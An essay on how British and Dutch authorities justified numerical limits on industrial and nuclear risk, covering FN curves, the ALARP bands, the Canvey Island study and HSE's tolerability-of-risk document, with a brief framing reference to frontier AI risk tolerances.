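# How Britain and the Netherlands Justified Numerical Limits on Industrial and Nuclear Risk, and What This Suggests for Frontier AI

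## What a numerical risk limit is and how one can be justified

A numerical risk limit is a stated probability of death, usually per year, above which an authority will not let a hazardous activity continue as it is. The limit may apply to the risk to one person living beside a chemical works or to the chance of a single accident that kills hundreds. British and Dutch authorities began writing down such limits in the late 1970s, for nuclear power stations and for plants that store or process dangerous substances, and have revised them after accidents and public inquiries. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have more recently started to set their own risk tolerances.

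Whoever sets a numerical risk limit has to show that 1 in 10,000, say, is a better limit than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. They also have to show that they have some right to choose for people who will bear the risk without having asked for it. Legitimation is the attempt to convince those people that the limit is justified and that whoever set it was entitled to do so.

### Hazard, risk and how engineers estimate it

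A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a tank of chlorine, a reactor core or a dam. Risk combines the chance of a particular harm in a particular period with how severe that harm would be. The plainest British account of these terms is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator of safety at work. The Executive wrote it for the general public and revised it in 1992, by which time its approach was spreading to other industries.

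Individual risk is the yearly chance that a given hazard kills one specified or hypothetical person. It depends heavily on who that person is. Averaged over the whole country, the yearly risk of dying from hang-gliding might be 1 in 20 million, a figure the Health and Safety Executive dismisses as meaningless. Among people who hang-glide, the Executive's tables give a risk of about 1 in 670. For a factory or a reactor, analysts usually consider an imaginary resident at a fixed spot. They multiply the probability of each accident by the probability that it would kill someone standing there, then add up the results.

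Societal risk is the chance that a single accident will kill many people. It can be high even where each person's individual risk is low. A shopper who spends an hour a week in a supermarket near a chemical site runs very little risk, but the shop is full of people all day, and a large release of gas could kill many of them.

The worst accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency from past cases alone, so they use quantified risk assessment. They list the failures that could start an accident, trace what might go wrong after each one in a branching diagram, and assign each branch a probability based on equipment records, experiments or judgement. In one simplified example from the Health and Safety Executive, the main pumps that feed water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying these gives a frequency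 of once in 10 million years for a pump failure with no shutdown. This assumes that the two failures are independent. A single fault that disabled both systems would make the true frequency far higher, but the calculation can include such a fault only if the analyst has thought of it.

Estimates of this kind can differ enormously, so a regulator who applies a limit is comparing an exact number with an uncertain one. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes an American dispute that began in 1969 over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. Staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, estimated about 1 in 1,000, while General Electric, which made reactors, estimated roughly 1 in 400 trillion. Operating experience could not verify very small probabilities, because confirming even 1 in 10 million would take generations.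 The Health and Safety Executive warned readers not to take a calculated 1 in a million literally. The figure meant an event about a hundred times less likely than dangers people can judge from experience, such as dying in a road accident this year.

### An invented plant and its FN curve

Suppose a plant can have three kinds of accident. The first kills one person and happens once in 1,000 years on average, the second kills 20 and happens once in 10,000 years, and the third kills 200 and happens once in 100,000 years.

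| Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident, per year | F: frequency of accidents killing N or more, per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

The third column gives the FN curve. At N = 1 all three accidents count, since each kills at least one person, so F is 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001. At N = 20 only the two larger accidents count, and at N = 200 only the largest does. On a graph with F on the vertical axis and N on the horizontal axis, both logarithmic, the curve descends in steps from left to right.

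The expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year, or an average of one every 200 years. Two fifths of that average comes from an accident that has about a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening in a 40-year working life, so a local authority can learn little from the average alone.

If the 20-death accident would kill the occupant of a house near the fence one time in ten, and the 200-death accident would kill her one time in two, her individual risk is 0.0001 × 0.1 plus 0.00001 × 0.5, or 15 in a million a year. Building a second row of houses next to hers would not change her individual risk, but it would shift the FN curve because the same accidents would kill more people.

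To turn the graph into a test, a regulator draws a criterion line across it. The general formula in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of a Dutch university textbook, is

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where C is the frequency allowed for accidents killing one or more, and α sets the slope. With α = 1, an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. With α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer.

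The slope alone can decide whether a plant passes. If C is 0.01 and α is 1, the line allows a frequency of 0.0005 at 20 deaths and 0.00005 at 200, and the invented plant passes easily at both points. If α is 2, the line allows only 0.000025 and 0.00000025, and the same plant fails by a factor of about four at 20 deaths and 40 at 200. The steeper slope, which the Dutch chose for their line, reflects the view that one accident killing 200 people is worse than 200 accidents killing one each. That view has some merit. The Health and Safety Executive observed that a large accident causes disruption and raises questions of responsibility and public accountability that scattered deaths do not. But the number of deaths is the same in both cases, so treating the large accident as worse is a value judgement, and someone has to take responsibility for it.

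The idea of a limit that tightens as accidents get bigger goes back to F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, in 1967. Regulators at the time judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a chosen set of "design basis" accidents, and Farmer, according to Wellock, found the choice arbitrary. He proposed considering the whole range of possible accidents instead. He plotted their probability against the release of iodine-131, a radioactive isotope, and drew a limit line for use in designing and siting reactors. He bent the line so that large releases had to be rarer still, because he believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Beattie (1975) later calculated the highest risk to any single member of the public from a reactor that kept to Farmer's line, and suggested that it would be negligible. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) pointed out that Farmer's line differs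 mathematically from an FN criterion. The line is a probability density, which concerns releases around a given size, whereas an FN curve gives the frequency of accidents of a given size or larger.

Both kinds of graph leave a lot out. The Health and Safety Executive would have preferred to use "detriment", meaning all the human, financial and political harms of an accident multiplied by their probability. It found no agreed way of valuing those harms, so it counted deaths instead. Even deaths are hard to count for a nuclear accident, because most would be from cancers that appear years later in people who might have developed cancer anyway.

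### Why tolerable does not mean acceptable

British regulators divide individual risk into three bands. Risk in the top band is unacceptable, and no benefit can justify it in ordinary circumstances. Risk in the bottom band is broadly acceptable because it is so small beside the other risks of life that the regulator need not ask for anything more, provided the level really is that low in practice. In the tolerable band between them, an operator may carry on but must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In law, the risk reaches that point when the cost of the next improvement is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

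The Health and Safety Executive put the top of the tolerable band at about 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public near a large plant. It based these figures mainly on risks people already ran at work and on the roads. It put the bottom of the band at about 1 in a million. The woman by the fence, at 15 in a million, is in the middle band. The plant therefore meets the limit, but its owners must still consider ways to reduce the risk, and they cannot reject a better valve just because the risk is already under 1 in 10,000.

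In the regulator's usage, accepting a risk means taking it "pretty well as it is". Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while still wanting it smaller. Much confusion comes from reading the upper boundary as a pass mark, when a risk below it is tolerable only while these conditions hold. If the benefit disappears, or the operator turns out to have neglected maintenance for years, a risk of 1 in 50,000 may stop being tolerable even if the estimate stays the same.

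Regulators can set a benchmark alongside a limit. A limit applies to everyone, and operators may not exceed it in ordinary circumstances. A benchmark is stricter. New plants should meet it because newer technology allows them to, but older plants may fall short.

### What can justify the number

The most common way to justify a numerical limit is to compare it with risks people already run. The Health and Safety Executive put the yearly chance of death at about 1 in 100 for someone who climbs rocks alone for five hours every weekend, 1 in a million from a gas fire or explosion at home, and 1 in 10 million from lightning. Such comparisons can expose a limit that is far out of line with other risks, but they leave out consent. The climber chooses to climb and enjoys it, whereas a family living beside a refinery may get neither the choice nor the benefit, and the regulator conceded that identical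 risks from two hazards do not mean the same thing to everyone. The comparisons also count every death equally, although a typical fatal accident takes about 35 years of life from its victim and a typical radiation-induced cancer about 15, so they overstate the radiation risk.

A second way to justify a limit is to infer it from decisions that governments or societies have already made. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, required the yearly chance of a tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000, and British regulators later cited that figure as a sign of how much risk of catastrophe the country would tolerate. Such precedents can show whether a new limit is consistent with old ones, but not whether the old ones were right or whether the people living behind the barrier knew the odds.

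Chauncey Starr, an American engineer and university dean, made the boldest version of this argument in 1969. He asked "How safe is safe enough?" and looked for the answer in people's behaviour. According to Wellock, Starr combined historical records of accidents and disease with insurance figures on the value of a life, compared the risks of various technologies with their benefits, and drew curves of acceptable risk. Nuclear power came out safer than almost anything else. Starr had hoped for such a result, because he thought over-cautious experts had made people irrationally afraid of reactors. Dutch flood engineers also adopted his method, which economists call revealed preference. They started with young men's yearly risk of dying in traffic, 1 in 10,000, and adjusted it by what TU Delft describes as a policy factor, ranging from 100 for mountain climbing, a voluntary risk, to 0.01 for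 living near a factory.

This approach assumes that accident statistics show what society, on reflection, finds acceptable. That is a strong assumption, because people drive on dangerous roads to get to work and take dangerous jobs when safer ones are unavailable. Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* examined the validity of Starr's equations as early as 1975.

Psychologists and decision analysts working for the American nuclear regulator raised a more basic objection. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report that became a book the following year, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that people accept options rather than risks, and that each option brings a risk along with its costs and benefits. A town might agree to the invented plant if the only alternative were no employment, but refuse it if a safer design cost 2% more. The plant's risk is the same in both cases,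 so no single figure can be "the acceptable risk" for the town, especially one taken from traffic or mining. British regulators partly accepted this point when they allowed that society might reasonably demand lower odds of harm where it had some choice about taking the risk, as with nuclear power. Despite the objection, a fixed limit can still be used to rule options out, but not to choose among those that remain.

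Cost-benefit analysis does at least compare options, by putting a money value on the deaths a measure would prevent and setting that against the measure's cost. Britain's Department of Transport valued a prevented road death at £660,000 in the early 1990s. At the invented plant, eliminating the 200-death accident would save 0.002 lives a year, or 0.08 over 40 years, which is worth about £53,000 at that valuation. Almost any serious engineering would cost more. The Health and Safety Executive treated the road figure as a minimum, to be raised for dreaded or involuntary risks and multiplied again where the existing risk is high, but it had no settled figure for either adjustment. The technique can show that one more safety system is worth buying, or that it clearly is not. But it does not account for who gains and who loses, so it cannot determine how much danger one household should bear so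 that a distant city has cheaper electricity.

Experts can vouch for the facts behind a limit, and new facts sometimes change it. When the International Commission on Radiological Protection raised its estimate of the cancer risk from radiation, British authorities cut the working dose limit for radiation workers from 50 millisieverts a year to 20. But expertise about the size of a risk cannot establish that people should bear it. The Health and Safety Executive wrote that final judgements on tolerability belonged to the people at risk and not to experts alone.

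The remaining justifications concern who decides and how. At a British public inquiry, an inspector hears the developer, the regulator and the objectors, then publishes a report with reasons. The hearing can force the regulator to explain in public where a figure came from. This is a real test, but it covers only one proposal at one site. Michael Barnes QC, who held the inquiry into a new reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, proposed a stricter limit for the public of 1 in 100,000 a year. The regulator took this to be his condition for finding that station acceptable, and declined to extend it to every industrial plant in the country.

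Consultation can gather views from a wider group. Britain's Health and Safety Commission, the body above the Executive, invited comments on the 1988 document and published all of them that November. Publishing the comments lets outsiders check whether the authority answered its critics. But the people who commented may not represent everyone exposed to the risk, and the silence of the others doesn't show that they agreed.

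Only a parliament can claim to decide for the whole country and to weigh nuclear power against coal, or cheap electricity against the fears of people in a coastal town. But its vote cannot correct a bad estimate of the risk, and it may never vote on the number. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. The figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 came from the regulator, which left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

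## Canvey Island and the British limit on multiple deaths

The British limit for accidents that kill many people comes from a study of Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary off Essex. In the 1970s, about 33,000 people lived there close to large stores of oil and liquefied gas. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimated how likely a disaster was and told the companies what to improve, and the government let the plants keep operating. Officials later treated the remaining risk as the most a community should have to bear.

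### How a planning dispute led to the study

In the early 1970s, Occidental and United Refineries won permission to build oil refineries on the island. The island already had two oil depots and a British Gas terminal for liquefied natural gas, and more refineries and chemical plants stood along the river in Thurrock. Residents could leave only by two roads, which met at a single roundabout.

The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, opposed the refineries. In July 1974 he held up the business of the Commons overnight with what he called the longest back-bench speech for over a century. He later described the result in Parliament (Hansard, 1978). The Environment Secretary, Anthony Crosland, ordered an inquiry into whether to cancel United Refineries' permission. The inspector who held it in early 1975 recommended cancellation. One of the assessors also suggested a study of all the hazards in the area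 together, including the chance that a fire or explosion at one plant would spread to another. The government put off its decision on the refinery and asked for the study.

Work began in April 1976, and engineers from the Safety and Reliability Directorate, part of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, did most of it for HSE. They visited the plants in an area nine miles long, worked out what could go wrong at each, and estimated how often it would happen and how many casualties it would cause. HSE told them to err on the side of pessimism. The team also invited residents to send in their views, and many did (Hansard, February 1978). The island's Conservative Association suggested ten ways the existing and proposed plants might endanger one another. When the report came out on 20 June 1978, the Employment Secretary, Albert Booth, told Parliament that the inquiry was the first of its kind in Britain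 and probably in the world (Hansard, 1978).

### The estimates before and after improvements

The main results appear in Dunster's *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk*, an article by HSE's deputy director general.

| Plants | Individual risk of death, per million per year | Chance of an accident killing more than 1,500, per million per year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing, as the engineers found them | 530 | 1,700 |
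| Existing, after improvements | 130 | 300 |
| Existing and proposed, as first planned | 920 | 2,910 |
| Existing and proposed, after improvements | 140 | 400 |

For the existing plants, the estimated chance of an accident killing more than 1,500 people was about 1 in 590 a year, or 1 in 15 over 40 years. The improvements HSE wanted were mostly ordinary engineering and good practice. They included higher walls around the oil depots to contain spills, water sprays to dilute escaping hydrogen fluoride, an end to the use of one gas pipeline, and strict enforcement of the speed limit for ships. With these improvements, the estimate fell to about 1 in 3,300 a year. Dunster thought the engineers had probably been too pessimistic, though it was hard to argue that they had overstated either the probabilities or the casualties by more than a factor of ten.

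Even the improved individual risk, 130 in a million (about 1 in 7,700), exceeds HSE's later limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. The comparison is rough because the Canvey figure covers a whole cluster of plants.

HSE concluded that the original risk had to be reduced, after which the existing plants could continue and the new refineries could go ahead. It reached these conclusions without a numerical limit. Dunster wrote that HSE had proposed no quantitative criteria for accepting risks and dealt with most situations case by case. He also denied that anyone could establish a general acceptable level, because acceptability depends on the benefits of an activity and on how hard it is to reduce the risk further. HSE therefore judged the improved plants on their merits in 1978, before there was a limit of 1 in 5,000 to compare them with.

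### How residents, inspectors and ministers responded

The conclusion about the refineries caused the most anger. About 1,000 people came to a public meeting six days after publication, and by Braine's account the report team completely failed to convince them. Castle Point district council called on the government to cancel United Refineries' permission. Braine called the conclusion "lunatic" in the Commons that August.

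The estimates give some support to each side. If every improvement were made, the new refineries would raise the yearly chance of the largest accidents from 300 to 400 in a million, an increase of a third. That was still less than a quarter of the 1,700 in a million that residents were already living with, so HSE could say that the island would be far safer than before even with the refineries. Braine's constituents thought they should have the improvements anyway, and saw no reason to give up part of the gain for two plants they had never wanted.

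Braine also attacked the report's methods. Its figure of three times the normal risk for people in the area was an average over nine miles, and he thought families next door to the gas terminal might face ten times that risk. Guy Barnett, a junior environment minister, replied that the engineers had assessed particular neighbourhoods, including five on Canvey close to the plants. Braine was also astonished that the report contained so little about how people would behave in an emergency. For most of the disasters it covered, the advice was to stay indoors and shut the windows.

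He had also noticed that the printed report had no appendix 10. When he asked about it, the government disclosed that the missing appendix was a British Gas paper on the hazards of liquefied natural gas. According to Hansard for July 1978, the decision to leave it out came too late for the printers to renumber the other appendices. The gas terminal was a sensitive subject because it accounted for about a third of the total risk and HSE had "serious doubts" about keeping so much liquefied gas there.

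Ministers were slow to reach a view. HSE had set no deadline for the improvements (Hansard, July 1978). In April 1979 Booth was still "re-examining the situation" (Hansard, April 1979). That June, after a change of government, his successor had not finished considering the report either (Hansard, June 1979). HSE served three enforcement notices on the gas terminal in April 1980. The last required extra precautions at the above-ground tanks and ran until May 1981 (Hansard, 1981). Braine told the Commons that the risk would still be unacceptable after every improvement (Hansard, 1980).

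Critics questioned the 1978 report's method and the size of its risk estimates. HSE commissioned further work, and its second Canvey report, in 1981, used a revised method and gave somewhat lower estimates, according to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard engineering reference.

Meanwhile the planning inquiry had reopened in 1980 so that everyone could respond to HSE's findings. The inspector found no real disagreement with HSE about the size of the risks, and thought the proposed refinery would add comparatively little. HSE had been willing to let the gas terminal stay, but the inspector judged it wrong to keep it so close to people's homes without a foolproof means of protecting them, as Hansard (1981) records. Michael Heseltine, who had pressed ministers on Braine's behalf in 1978, was now Environment Secretary, and papers listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation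 show that he proposed the government's response. In March 1981 the government announced another inquiry.

### From one site to a national criterion

Ten years later the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Substances, which advised the Health and Safety Commission, completed a study of dangerous goods moving by road and rail and through ports. The committee needed a way to judge whether the risks it had calculated were too high. The Health and Safety Executive explained in 1992 that the committee took a point from the second Canvey report at which it considered societal risk just tolerable for a local community, a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident killing 500 people. The committee then drew a criterion line through that point with a slope of −1, which made no extra allowance for public aversion to large accidents.

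A line with this slope has the form F = C/N. Putting in the Canvey point gives

1/5,000 = C/500, so C = 0.1 and F = 0.1/N.

For 50 deaths, the line allows a frequency of 0.1/50, or 1 in 500 a year.

The committee applied this line to other ports, and to individual road and rail routes so that nobody living beside one would face a higher societal risk than the people of Canvey. It set a second line a thousand times lower, below which it treated the risk as negligible. Across the country as a whole, thousands of journeys add up to a larger risk than that from one port, so the committee multiplied Canvey's risk per tonne of dangerous goods by all the tonnes that passed through Britain's ports. It called the result a "national scrutiny level". Risks close to that level would deserve a special study, but the committee could not decide whether national risk also became intolerable at that point.

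HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) moved the point. Under its criterion, the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The frequency is the same as in 1991, but it now applies to a tenth as many deaths. With a slope of −1, C falls to 0.01, and the whole line is ten times stricter. (It is the line that the invented plant in the previous section passed.)

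HSE again cited Canvey, writing that Parliament had discussed the reports and that, after improvements, the risk was "deemed by Ministers to be just tolerable". It added that the advisory committee had later endorsed the limit in its transport study. But the line the committee endorsed allows 50 deaths ten times as often as HSE's limit does.

HSE's 1992 document gives another version. It puts the improved risk at Canvey at about 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident causing more than 1,500 casualties, and uses this figure as a comparison for reactors. The last two columns of the table below show what each figure would imply if a line of slope −1 ran through it.

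| Figure | Deaths | Frequency per year | C | Frequency for 50 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 estimate, existing plants after improvements | more than 1,500 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.45 | 1 in 110 |
| 1992 description of the improved site | more than 1,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.3 | 1 in 170 |
| 1991 transport criterion | 500 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 500 |
| 2001 criterion | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |

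Going by the 1992 description, Canvey itself fails both of the criteria that officials derived from the site. The 1991 line allows an accident with more than 1,500 deaths only once in 15,000 years, and the estimated frequency at the improved site is three times that limit. It is thirty times the 2001 limit, which is once in 150,000 years.

HSE gave no reason for the change from 500 deaths to 50 when it set out the 2001 criterion. The 1992 document gives both 1,500 and 500, in different chapters, and does not reconcile them. The 1,500 "casualties" appear to be all deaths, rather than about 500 deaths plus injuries. Dunster's table counts deaths, and HSE's director, John Rimington, told reporters that the Canvey accident "would kill 1,500 people", according to Connor's *Nuclear disaster 'is million-to-one chance'*.

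The change to 50 may have a better explanation. The 2001 criterion covers one company's site, whereas the Canvey studies covered a whole district of refineries, depots and shipping. If ten sites share a district, each has to be about ten times safer for the total risk to stay the same. HSE also intended the criterion particularly for cases where there is some choice about accepting the hazard. Either consideration could justify a stricter number, but HSE did not connect either to the factor of ten. The factor therefore rests on HSE's authority and cannot be derived from what happened at Canvey.

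The 2001 point alone did not define a line, so HSE's staff later had to supply one. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now-withdrawn instructions for inspectors of major-hazard sites, assumed a slope of −1 through that point and noted that Britain had no other adopted criterion for societal risk. The line spread through the industry. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) reports that sites with their own company criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's.

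The limit has been soft in practice. The same guidance labelled the region above the line "uncomfortably high", but stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions where the risk was purely societal. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily and leave larger ones until they replaced old plant. HSE estimated societal risk around Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites and found that about 50 exceeded the criterion.

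### Whether the decision on Canvey shows what society tolerates

The limit rests on the argument that ministers knew the risk at Canvey and let the site continue, so society must regard that level of risk as tolerable. Chauncey Starr drew the same kind of inference from accident statistics. The Canvey inference has a clear advantage because HSE published its estimates and defended them in front of those affected, whereas people who drive to work have seldom seen the odds, let alone discussed them. Residents told the engineers what to look for, their MP forced the release of a missing appendix, and critics obtained a second report with a revised method. An inspector heard the objections and still accepted HSE's view of the size of the risk. In 1992, HSE defended using the Canvey figures for road, rail and ports by citing this record of public inquiries, the debate among ministers and in Parliament,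 and the similarity of the hazards.

That is more scrutiny than most risk limits get, and it is a good reason to take the estimates seriously. It is weaker support for the limit, because the inquiries and debates examined a group of plants, and nobody asked Parliament whether 1 in 5,000 was the highest risk a British community should bear. HSE gave no date or reference for the ministers' judgement that the risk was just tolerable, and the record up to spring 1981 shows that they postponed a judgement and ordered more inquiries. The inspector's report is also an awkward precedent for the limit, because the inspector accepted HSE's estimates but still thought it wrong to leave the largest single source of risk where it was.

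Even if ministers did make the judgement, a decision to let a site operate shows at most that its risk is no higher than the limit. The limit itself might be higher, since ministers might also have tolerated 1 in 2,000. They did tolerate more for a time, as the plants kept operating after June 1978 at an estimated 1 in 590, with no deadline for improvement. If continued operation proves that society tolerates a risk, it proves this for the unimproved plants too, which HSE had said were too dangerous to leave as they were. HSE could reply that people will accept a high risk for a few years while someone is reducing it. That is sensible, but it makes tolerability depend on the circumstances as well as the level of risk.

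Any alternative at Canvey would have been expensive. Booth told Parliament that the plants made up a significant part of the country's oil, gas and petrochemical industries and were closely tied to its North Sea resources. Even cancelling permission for a refinery that did not yet exist could have led to a claim for compensation, which Braine said the district council could not possibly pay. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Minutes of Ministerial Committee on Economic Strategy* (1981) show that the gas terminal went to the Cabinet's committee on economic strategy that year. A government may keep an important site open because closing it would be too expensive, without thinking the same risk tolerable at a new warehouse that could just as easily go somewhere else.

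The residents had not agreed to the risk. Their council, their MP and the people at the public meeting all opposed the new refineries, and Braine wanted the gas terminal moved as well. HSE stated in 2001 that society as a whole can tolerate a risk without everyone agreeing to have it imposed on them. No government could run a country in which every neighbourhood could veto every hazard. But society as a whole was mostly people who used the gas and lived nowhere near the terminal. Their willingness to tolerate the risk is little evidence that the arrangement was fair to the 33,000 people on the island. The islanders had at least been able to question HSE's engineers in person. HSE applied the same standard to people living beside freight lines and chemical works elsewhere in Britain, who had no such meeting or inquiries.

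## The nuclear inquiries and the Tolerability of Risk document

At Canvey, officials judged one group of plants and only later drew a general limit from the case. For nuclear power, the call for a general limit came from Sir Frank Layfield QC, the planning inspector who held the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. In 1986 he recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable, so that people could respond. HSE published a document setting out its figures in 1988, defended the figures at a second inquiry and revised the document in 1992.

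### Sizewell B and Layfield's recommendation

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), the state-owned company that generated power in England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell. The design was American, and Britain had until then chosen gas-cooled reactors for its power stations, so objectors could question an unfamiliar technology as well as a new building. The inquiry sat for 340 days, heard 195 witnesses and received more than 4,000 letters of objection (Kay, 2001, *Meeting of closed minds*).

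Layfield supported the station, but he was unhappy that the public knew so little about how the regulator judged safety. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), he wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He wanted guidelines on tolerable levels of individual and social risk, for workers and for the public. As a first step, he recommended that HSE publish a document that would allow the public, experts and Parliament to express an opinion.

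HSE's nuclear inspectors had already published numerical standards for judging reactor designs in their 1979 Safety Assessment Principles. HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992) records that Layfield found differences between the 1979 principles and the CEGB's own design criteria, and asked both bodies to remove the avoidable ones. Engineers could therefore look up what the inspectors expected of a reactor, but Suffolk residents had much less information about why meeting those expectations was safe enough.

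Publishing such an explanation was new. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recalled that people had until then tended to treat the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. Many experts thought the calculations too uncertain and difficult for the public to grasp. Others said openly that most people only wanted to hear that there was no risk, and that discussing risk would provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone. HSE replied that many people were bothered, and had become more so since Layfield wrote.

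### The 1988 document and its 24 commenters

When the Energy Secretary approved Sizewell B, he promised to promote public discussion of nuclear safety. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* on 4 February 1988, and the government described it in the Lords as a contribution to that discussion (Hansard, 1988).

HSE's director general, John Rimington, chaired the working group behind the document. The members listed in the 1992 edition include the head of the Safety and Reliability Directorate, whose engineers had done most of the Canvey study, and Dunster, who had written up its results. The list also includes the director of the National Radiological Protection Board, the chief inspector of pollution, a professor of software reliability, an Oxford psychologist and the chairman of an industrial gas company. The group was well qualified to estimate risks and explain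 how people perceive them, but the list names no one from an objectors' group or a town near a reactor. However, the Health and Safety Commission, which sat above HSE, had nine members representing employers, employees, local authorities and the public.

In July 1988 the Energy Secretary, Cecil Parkinson, told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had responded to the Commission's invitation to comment (Hansard, 1988). The Commission had also consulted its Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, and agreed with it that the proposed levels of risk should be tolerable for the present and planned programme of pressurised water reactors, provided that strict and comprehensive regulation continued.

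Twenty-four responses is very few compared with the 4,000 letters about Sizewell. People living near a proposed reactor have an obvious reason to write, but nobody in particular has a reason to write about a table of probabilities that applies everywhere. The low response left HSE with little of the public opinion that Layfield had wanted to base the evaluation on.

The Commission had already taken its position by the time outsiders could read the comments. It sent ministers its response on 26 July 1988. HSE later said the comments were published in November 1988, but a minister gave the date as 9 January 1989 (Hansard, 1989).

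### From dangerous jobs to a limit for the public

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) began deriving its individual limits with workers. It looked for the highest yearly risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily ran, and put it at about 1 in 1,000. The riskier groups it had in mind included miners at the coal face, roofers and offshore oil workers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, ran a higher risk. HSE therefore thought it reasonable to use about 1 in 1,000 as the line between what a large group might just tolerate for much of a working life and what only exceptional groups should face. A worker who ran that risk every year for 40 years would have about a 4% chance of dying from the work.

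Most radiation workers were well inside this limit. HSE estimated that a dose of 1 millisievert a year carried a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. Average doses at nuclear installations ranged from 1 to 5 millisieverts a year, which gives risks between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The National Radiological Protection Board recommended that workers not regularly exceed 15 millisieverts a year, which at the same rate gives a risk of about 1 in 1,300. A normally run power station could therefore stay open under HSE's limit.

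This argument starts from evidence about death rates, although HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made the highest rates hard to estimate. But it takes a judgement to get from the risk workers ordinarily run to the most they should run. That judgement is open to the same objection as Starr's curves, because people may take dangerous jobs when they can't find safer ones. The argument also makes the limit depend on how dangerous the worst ordinary jobs are at the time. If those jobs had been twice as safe, the limit would have been 1 in 2,000, even if nuclear power and people's opinions of it had been the same.

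HSE then derived the limit for the public from the limit for workers. It said it "seems clear" that if 1 in 1,000 was the maximum risk for a worker, the maximum for any member of the public from any single large plant should be at least ten times lower, which gives 1 in 10,000. After deriving this limit, HSE remarked that it would "as it happens" equal the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident. HSE also compared it with the average chance of developing a fatal cancer, which is about 1 in 300 a year. Living at the limit would increase that chance by about 3%.

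There are good reasons for giving the public a lower limit than workers. Workers are paid for the risk and can leave the job, while the people near a plant include children and may get no particular benefit from it. HSE observed that people demand much lower levels of involuntary risk than of the risks they accept for themselves. This supports a reduction but does not show how large it should be, since a factor of 20 or 100 would fit the observation just as well as ten. HSE had argued only that the reduction should be *at least* tenfold, and then adopted exactly ten.

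The limit is close to the average risk of dying on the roads. More than 5,000 people a year died in traffic, out of about 57 million, or roughly 1 in 11,000. This shows that the limit is a familiar level of risk, but HSE did not derive it from road deaths and might well have kept it if they had been half as common. The comparison also sets the risk to a plant's worst-placed neighbour against a national average that includes people who hardly ever travel. The most exposed road users run a far higher risk than that average, so the limit is somewhat stricter than it looks.

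Newspaper readers could easily mistake the comparison for the justification. Connor's report on the 1992 edition quoted the sentence about traffic accidents but did not mention workers or the division by ten. It also put the quotation straight after the figure of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, so a reader might have thought that figure was the risk of dying on the roads.

The lower boundary, 1 in a million per year, rests on a claim about behaviour. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) noted that this is about the yearly risk of electrocution at home. It argued that such a small risk does not worry people or make them change their ordinary habits, provided that there is some benefit and someone takes proper precautions. The death rates are again sound evidence, and most people do use electric kettles without worrying. But they might worry more about the same risk from a reactor,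 as HSE itself recognised, because people cannot sense radiation, it can harm unborn children, and many people dread it. HSE therefore has to justify the boundary as the point where a regulator may reasonably stop asking for improvements, whatever people feel about the hazard. This is a defensible way to use inspectors' time, but it makes the boundary more a rule for regulators than a finding about the public.

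The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started from background risk instead. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, its advisory committee urged it to set safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that the commission held two workshops, published a draft for comment and tried the goals for two years before adopting a final version in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission thought this low enough that people living nearby would have no special concern. Taking 0.1% of HSE's cancer figure of 1 in 300 gives 1 in 300,000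 a year, thirty times stricter than the British limit for the public. But the American figures are goals, which the commission will not use as the sole basis for licensing a plant. The British figure is a ceiling, with a duty to reduce risk further below it. Choosing 0.1% was also as much a judgement as dividing by ten. Chauncey Starr had suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, the same as HSE's, and the Atomic Industrial Forum, an American industry body, had suggested 1 in 100,000.

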